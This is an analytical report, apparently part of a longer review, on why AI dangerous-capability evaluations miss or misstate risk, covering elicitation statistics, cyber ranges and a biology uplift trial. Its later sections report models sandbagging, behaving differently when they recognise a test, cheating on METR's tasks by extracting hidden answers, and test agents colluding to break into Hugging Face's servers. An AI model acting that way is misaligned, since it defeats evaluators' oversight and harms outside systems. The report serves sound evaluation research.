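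A fixed test may also cover less of the threshold than a count of vulnerabilities found in the wild. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks requires a model to find unknown vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for the vulnerability, and ExploitGym gives it a description, so neither tests discovery. SCONE-bench does, but only in smart contracts, which are not the hardened critical systems in OpenAI's definition. A search for zero-days in hardened critical systems comes much closer to that definition. An assessor deciding on a level would want evidence from such a search to judge discovery, and fixed tests to compare models. Combining the two takes expert judgement because vulnerabilities found in the wild and points on ExploitBench have no common unit.

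### Scoring the deployed system instead of the model

A company that buys an AI product usually can't test the model in such depth, and much of its risk comes from what it has connected the model to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* for such companies in November 2025. In it, "capabilities" means what a deployed system can do inside an organisation, including the data it can read and the actions it can take. The scheme's starting question is what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it.

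The assessor scores the system on four dimensions. System criticality is how much the organisation depends on it. Autonomy is how far it can act without a person's approval. Access permissions are what it can read, change or run. Impact radius is the most harm that could plausibly result from one bad event. The formula multiplies them:

Risk = Criticality × Autonomy × Permission × Impact

The alliance gives the example of an AI agent that can change access permissions in a company's live systems. The agent scores 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact, which multiply to 54. The published total is 48, which must be an error, since no four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. A tool that suggests marketing text scores 1 on everything, for a total of 1.

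A more important inconsistency is that the alliance describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table has only three points, from 1 for low to 3 for high. The agent's total of 54 is two-thirds of the maximum of 81 on a three-point scale, but less than a tenth of the maximum of 625 on a five-point scale. Totals from two companies can be compared only if both used the same scale.

Multiplying the scores makes some improvements look very effective. If the company required a person to approve every change, the agent's autonomy might fall from 2 to 1, which would halve its total to 27. Restricting its permissions from 3 to 2 would instead reduce the original total to 36. That restriction would probably lower the impact radius too, because the alliance's definition of impact takes the system's permissions and autonomy into account. If impact also fell to 2, the total would be 24. The scorer would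 then be counting part of the same change twice, so the total may fall faster than the risk does.

The company then has to convert the total into a tier. The alliance describes low, medium and high risk by their consequences and matches each tier to a share of the more than 240 security controls in its AI Controls Matrix. A high-risk system needs nearly all of them. But the alliance doesn't say which totals belong to which tier. A system that scores 2, or medium, on all four dimensions gets a total of 16, and a company that divided the range up to 81 into equal thirds would call it low risk. The alliance sensibly advises companies to keep the four scores and the reasons for them, since two systems with the same total can have different problems.

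The four scores and the tier depend on the assessor's judgement. Some of the evidence is fairly concrete, such as a list of the accounts an agent can use. The worst plausible event is harder to agree on, particularly for a system that has never failed.

The formula has no separate term for the skill of the underlying model. If the company replaced the model in its access-control agent with one that was far better at hacking, the criticality, autonomy and permissions would stay the same. The better model might do much more damage if an outsider hijacked it, so the assessor ought to consider a higher impact score. But the impact score in this example is already 3, the highest on the published table, so the total would still be 54.

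## Why a low score does not show that a capability is absent

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of producing a working exploit each time someone asks for one. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has a 74% chance of seeing only failures (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), and would probably then report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one working exploit (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

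At the usual 95% confidence, the ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds that figure. A hundred failures in a row would lower the limit to about 3%. To exclude a rate above 1%, the tester would need 299 failures in a row.

How much a 3% success rate matters depends on what the user loses when an attempt fails. An exploit either runs or it doesn't, so an attacker can have a program make the attempts overnight and keep whichever one works. Someone who follows faulty laboratory instructions may lose weeks before finding out. Attempts at the same task are also rarely independent. A model that misreads a piece of code may misread it every time, in which case the hundredth attempt is of little use to either the tester or the attacker.

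More attempts reduce statistical uncertainty only for the prompts, tools and time limits that the tester chose. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can set a lower bound on what a model can do, through its successes, but no upper bound. They know of no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

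### Better tools, more attempts and later improvements

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much it can change a score. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo (now long out of date) at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the unchanged model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

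In early 2026, a new scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on a test of making low-level code run faster. With it, the model reached a 427-fold speedup, so its result in Anthropic's standard set-up must have been below 214-fold. Anthropic had set a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. If it had used only the standard set-up, it would have recorded that the model could not do 40 hours of expert work on this task.

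Testers also limit time and attempts, because every run costs money. The test by Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash thirty commands, so a challenge it would have solved with a thirty-first counted as a failure. Fixed limits are more useful for comparing models than for ruling out a capability, because an attacker with a valuable target can spend more.

A score can also go out of date, even if the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart point out that further training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with a model may let it do tasks it previously failed. A model may also learn a missing skill from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might succeed if the user supplied the right documents. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can keep improving how they use a copy long after the developer tested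 it.

To allow for such improvements, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the model's scaffolding and tools. None of them thought this was more likely than not. Asking about the near future is sensible, but the answers are forecasts by people whose experience with the model came partly from earlier versions.

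Elicitation sometimes fails so badly that the score is worthless. Anthropic used its Subversion Strategy test to see whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice during testing but still do it at least once in wide use. Anthropic found the model so clearly under-elicited that it had no confidence in the results. Readers who didn't know this would have found a low score reassuring.

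For misuse, there is at least a standard for enough effort, which is that testers must be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safeguards and permission to train it on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if an attacker steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state with specialists and a large budget.

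This standard is more useful to a developer than the general claim that no test gives an upper bound on capability. A developer doesn't need to know everything its model could do if it can show that realistic attackers would get less out of it than its own testers did. That is difficult to show in public because, as the *Singapore Consensus* warns, methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. Testers may therefore have to withhold the best evidence that they tried hard enough.

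### Models that hold back

Good elicitation assumes that the model is trying. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, can lower a score however skilled the testers are. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers several reasons a model might sandbag. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would presumably lower its score on a test of deception. It might also hold back to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic adds that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a model could sandbag without having plans of its own.

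Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, from February, gives reasons for doubting that these possibilities had occurred. Anthropic tests dangerous capabilities on a version of each model trained to refuse less often. It found no legible evidence of sandbagging in the Opus 4.6 version and considered sandbagging very unlikely, but conceded that it is hard to test for directly in many domains.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to sandbag, or deliberately hold back, on its capability tests, partly because it trained the model to do well on similar mathematics and software tasks. It says that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage, which it did not train the model to do well on.

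Its other argument is that the model was too unreliable to keep up a pretence. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident, even in programming work, for which Anthropic had heavily optimised it. A model hiding something across many tests would have to be far more consistent than that. Even with a 99% chance of succeeding in each test, it would have only a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 independent tests.

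This is a good argument that a model is not carrying out an elaborate deception, but a weaker argument that it is not deliberately doing mediocre work. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic instructed ten versions of an older model to behave oddly and had an automated auditor look for the problem in each. The auditor found seven of the ten problems. One of the three it missed was a form of passive sandbagging on research, which Anthropic says could be confused with ordinary lack of skill.

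Testers can try to remove sandbagging by training the model on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. It would not work for a kind of attack that no one has thought of, because no one could write the training examples.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell when someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has shown that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. It adds that some models reason about how to respond. In February, Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to identify its test scenarios at a low but nontrivial rate. The two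 estimates may differ partly because some tests are much more obviously artificial than others.

It is difficult to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The simplest method is to count how often it mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can notice without mentioning it. The version of Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals mentioned tests less often than the ordinary version, but Anthropic expected both to recognise them equally often, because the ordinary version tends to bring up testing when it refuses a request. In a separate account of its auditing methods, Anthropic chose its main case studies from conversations in which the model did not mention being in a test, but warned that the lack of a mention was weak evidence that it had not noticed. By August, according to Kumari, Anthropic thought its models might recognise tests more consistently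 than its researchers believed.

A model's behaviour can depend on whether it is told about a test. In an unfinished study in the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the result for a set of programming tasks called ImpossibleCode. The model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same wording made no significant difference before this training.

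That experiment measured propensity, and a model that cheats less when observed is not necessarily hiding any skill. Evaluation awareness directly undermines tests of propensity, but it lowers capability scores only if the model also has some reason to do worse. It could raise them if a model that recognised a test tried harder or looked for ways to cheat.

Anthropic uses several methods to reduce the problem. For Opus 4.6, it identified patterns of internal activity associated with the belief that a situation is a test, suppressed them, and ran most of its important alignment tests with and without the suppression. It also bases test scenarios on real work inside the company. Kumari reports that Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as evidence from monitoring models in actual use.

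Monitoring also has weaknesses. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an Anthropic evaluation, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also finds Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities somewhat circular, because the evidence comes from tests that a model with such capabilities might have distorted. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now. The models' visible clumsiness supports it, but that evidence gets weaker as models become more capable.

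### A model of how tests miss a threshold

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe these failures mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and use four quantities:

- *y*ₜ is the AI system's true level of danger at time *t*, which nobody observes directly.
- *r*(*y*) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level *y*. A higher value means that testers are more likely to detect a capability at that level if the system has it.
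- *ŷ* is the highest level of danger that the tests have detected.
- *y*\* is the threshold that policymakers care about.

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms, so *ŷ* can't exceed *y*ₜ. Once the system has passed the threshold, the tests miss this only if every test between *y*\* and *y*ₜ fails to detect it. The chance of that is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

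This is the continuous version of multiplying 0.97 by itself ten times. Each small stretch of the scale above the threshold gives the testers another chance to notice, so the probability of missing everything shrinks as the stretches add up. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the average gap between the true level and the detected level settles at 1/*k*, so doubling the sensitivity halves the gap.

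In their illustration, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. They compare a strong set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive, then examine what happens if sensitivity collapses at high levels because nobody has built the harder tests. The table shows average delays in time steps, excluding crossings that the tests never detect.

| Where the tests work | Strong tests | Weak tests |
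|---|---|---|
| Equally well at every level | Almost never miss the crossing; delay 0.5 | Miss it just under 10% of the time; delay 1.5 |
| Well up to level 6, poorly above it | Miss it about 10% of the time; delay just under 0.5 | Miss it 40% of the time; delay 1.27 |
| Well up to level 6, with the threshold moved above that point | Miss it more than 80% of the time; delay about 1 | Miss it more than 80% of the time; delay about 1 |

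The formula reproduces the weak tests' results if their sensitivity is 0.5. If that sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%. Sensitivity below the threshold is the same in both cases and does not affect whether the tests detect the crossing.

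The main result is that testers need sensitive tests both above and below the threshold. Tests that stop just short of the danger they are meant to detect will usually miss it, even if they are excellent at lower levels. If testers put all their effort into the hardest tests, they have little idea how quickly a system is approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers.

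The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that *r*(*y*) would be hard to estimate for real tests. The single scale is also a considerable simplification, because a model's level can differ between skills. Bova and colleagues expect sandbagging to reduce sensitivity most at high levels of danger, where the table shows the largest effect.

The formula may understate the problem of poor elicitation because it assumes that each stretch of the scale gives testers an independent chance to detect the danger. If the testers use the same inadequate scaffold throughout, all their tests may fail together, and adding more tests will help much less than the formula suggests.

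### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Tests can also overstate a capability when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

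METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

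| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer could choose how to score cheating and so decide whether the model had crossed a threshold between those two figures.

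None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its skill at software work. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

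Extracting hidden source code is itself a skill. Evaluators have good reason to exclude it from a test of programming ability, but someone assessing whether the same model could carry out cyberattacks would want it recorded. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three estimates.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Its evidence was OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures and assumes that no sudden jump had occurred.

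OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without its usual guardrails, which outsiders normally lack.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of cheating would therefore not show that a model cheats less, just as a low capability score does not show that a capability is absent.

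### Assigning a level that nobody can rule out

Developers have to assign capability levels despite this uncertainty. OpenAI has sometimes assumed the higher level until it has evidence against it. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and used the same reasoning in its August decision on GPT-6 Astra.

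The argument for this practice is that releasing a dangerous model too freely can do more harm than restricting a harmless one. If a developer restricts a harmless model, its customers face unnecessary refusals and delays until further testing clears it. But people may die before anyone notices that a dangerous model was released too freely, and nobody can recall published weights.

Requiring a developer to assume the higher capability level until tests show otherwise also gives it a reason to test well. A weak test gains it nothing, because it has to produce convincing evidence to get fewer restrictions. If it could assume the lower level until a test proved otherwise, poor elicitation would save it money on both testing and safeguards.

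When a company rates a model "High" because it could not rule out a capability, security teams and biologists may lose help with ordinary work over a capability the model doesn't have. The level also becomes less informative, because "High" may mean that the model demonstrated the capability or only that the company could not rule it out. A reader comparing two models needs to know which. Developers could easily fix this by publishing the reason alongside the level.

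Strictly applied, the rule would put every model at the highest level, since no test gives an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Someone still has to judge when the doubt is serious enough to act on. That judgement has greater consequences at higher levels, since OpenAI may have to halt the development of a model it treats as Critical. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way round it.

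Anthropic faced this choice with Opus 4.6 and decided the other way. The model reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests of AI research ability. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that it was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic described the result as a "gray zone" in which it could not cleanly rule out the higher level. It kept the model below that level, mainly because of the survey of 16 staff.

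METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not give enough evidence to show this. METR's confidence came partly from evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In a separate review of the model's potential for sabotage, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have that kind of evidence.

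## Whether a high score predicts harm outside the test

A model can also pass a test and still be of little use for the real task the test represents. In biology, leading models outperform experts on written questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. But that work also requires handling equipment, keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The only way to find out how much models help with these tasks is to test people doing them in a laboratory.

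### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received the goals of the tasks but no instructions for reaching them, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

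The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

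The groups differed by one person on the core sequence, which is well within chance. The models seem to have helped more with growing cells. That difference fell just short of statistical significance in the full group (*P* = 0.059) and was significant among regular attenders (*P* = 0.025), though dropping people after random assignment makes a comparison less reliable. People with the models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

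Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86%.

### What the trial can rule out

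The bottom of that interval would mean the models made a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, and the top would mean they made a novice more than two and a half times as likely to succeed. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't multiply a typical beginner's chances tenfold, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

The result for the core sequence is even less conclusive. If the models had really multiplied the completion rate by 1.42, a group of 76 would have had about seven successes instead of five, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

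Subject experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the novices' success rate, predicting 27% and 12%. Developers rely on this kind of expert judgement when they assign capability levels, but the experts here expected a difficult laboratory procedure to be much easier for beginners than it was.

Some features of the trial probably made the models look less useful than they could be. About 40% of the people who had them never uploaded an image, although asking about a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious use. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more use would not necessarily have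 helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Other features made the work easier than a real project. The participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately, without having to use the result of one in the next. A novice who succeeded at all three core tasks would still be some way from being able to make a virus alone.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The result also does not cover trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. For the models of late 2026, it mainly shows that high scores on written tests are not enough to establish that novices will succeed.

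The trial also doesn't settle whether the models of 2025 had reached a developer's threshold. OpenAI assigned its High level for biology to ChatGPT agent while the trial was under way. That level requires "meaningful" help, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold gain is meaningful.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Cybersecurity testers can build a realistic copy of the place where the harm would occur, which makes their job easier in one respect. A cyber range is a simulated network that a person or model attacks from start to finish. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must steal data from a protected database inside a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones and include stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another.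 AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

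Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was twice as reliable. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. But the later version also finished AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had not done. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

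These results depend on how much computing the tester lets the model use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven earlier models. Each doubling of computing added roughly the same amount to their progress, with no sign of levelling off.

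AISI says the simulation leaves out several things that protect real companies. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also starts inside the network, so the model doesn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI still listed the same omissions.

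The lack of alarms in the simulation could make a large difference. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who would end the attack, the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that finished 60% of its attempts in the simulation would then finish only about 12% on the defended network. Real steps are not equally likely to raise an alarm, and a model might act more quietly on a network that appeared to have alarms. A 12% success rate may also be enough for an attacker with many targets.

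### The same networks with a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of defenders. They had an AI agent attack several simulated networks, then repeated the attacks while a second agent tightened security, watched for intruders and responded to them.

| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker facing an effective defender |
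|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 6 machines | Captured every target | Captured none |
| Larger test network, 30 machines | Captured every target | Captured none |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Business exercise | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

Some of the conditions favored the defenders. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine it was protecting, and attackers on the two test networks had only an hour. Mayoral-Vilches and several co-authors work for a robot security company, and others work for the firm that supplied the last two exercises. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders and better simulations are worth buying.

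In their least successful defence, a smaller model protecting the business network noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 had. But it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A company that has alarms but nobody who responds to them competently may be nearly as exposed as the network in AISI's simulation.

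RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends adding active defenders to tests, and AISI plans to do so. One reason is that undefended networks are becoming too easy to reveal differences between the best models. For risk assessment, the more important reason is that the same attacker can go from total success to total failure when only the defence changes, so a score from an undefended network doesn't give the probability of success against a real company.

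### The case against inferring risk from cyber tests

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even a perfect simulation of a defended network would leave out the attackers' decisions. They start from the usual method of risk assessment, which is to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A test that shows a model can write malware identifies a hazard. It also helps estimate the frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But the frequency also depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy for them to use and helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

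Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails at almost no cost, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the scammers. They also cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If that is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes measures the wrong skill.

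The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look because a count of reported attacks can't show who wrote the emails or how much money each one made. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tried their method on a case of their own. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant during an attack, without mentioning the purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded, answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Despite these results, they rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already understood them but did not let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

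That conclusion is plausible, but the two experts reached it by judgement. Their method adds the right questions to a capability test, though it includes no way to measure the answers. They don't define "moderate" on a fixed scale, so another pair of experts could weigh the same factors and decide that the risk was high.

The best reason to keep running capability tests is that nobody can predict which skills attackers will take up. A skill that seems impractical today may become practical when prices fall or tools improve, and a test can provide early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this argument and reply that researchers have limited time and must still choose what to test. They named two developments that would worry them more: automation of the work that follows a break-in, and capable open-weight models without safety training. Both had largely arrived by late 2026. AISI's simulation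 consists almost entirely of work that follows a break-in, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 has completed multi-stage simulated attacks without refusing.

### A year of banned accounts

Most evidence of how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

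The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most of the activity was preparation, with 67% of the accounts having used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

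The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't measure how much more harm attackers did. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample isn't representative even of the accounts Anthropic banned. They also say better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score adds up the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score well above zero with no known victim. The score is designed to show defenders what deserves attention, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

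In one case, the damage was confirmed. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 on a group it calls GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group had built software that let Claude Code carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for a person. It received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores each used. The danger came from how the group linked the techniques together. A 32-step simulation can test that ability, unlike a set of separate puzzles.

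This evidence answers part of the 2025 critique. Attackers have adopted AI for serious operations, and at least one group has used it to do most of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought would make AI more dangerous. They may have been right about phishing, since its use among the banned accounts fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year. Their objection to the method also still holds, because the study doesn't link a score on ExploitBench or The Last Ones to a number of victims. Anthropic also can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

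The simulation and the banned accounts together suggest that models can do more than attackers are using them for. Mythos Preview can move through an undefended network with little trouble, while few of the known attackers asked a model for help with that stage. If capability comes before use, testing can give advance warning, but the length of the gap is unknown. Guru and colleagues observed a modest shift during the year from building tools towards working inside victims' networks.

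According to Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This counts against the prediction that any model with such scores will cause disaster as soon as it is released. It is weaker evidence against a gradual rise in ordinary crime. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and most criminals are presumably less skilled at defeating them than AISI's red team was.

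### When a test reached a real company

Some of the clearest evidence that skills shown in tests carry over to real systems came from an accident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Over several days, agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

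The agents were looking for answers, mostly to the hardest tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

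The cheating could have inflated the models' scores, as it could have in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents also found and used unknown vulnerabilities in a real company's systems, and the test awarded no points for this. Other developers' models cheat too. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI caught cheating by all five leading models it evaluated.

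The break-in partly fills the gap in AISI's simulation, because Hugging Face was a working company with staff who could respond. But it involved only one company, and the agents had combined the work of many separate runs, using an unusually large amount of computing. The test conditions also affected how the models behaved. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. Ordinary customers are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour, but this offers little reassurance about attackers, who would ask for it.

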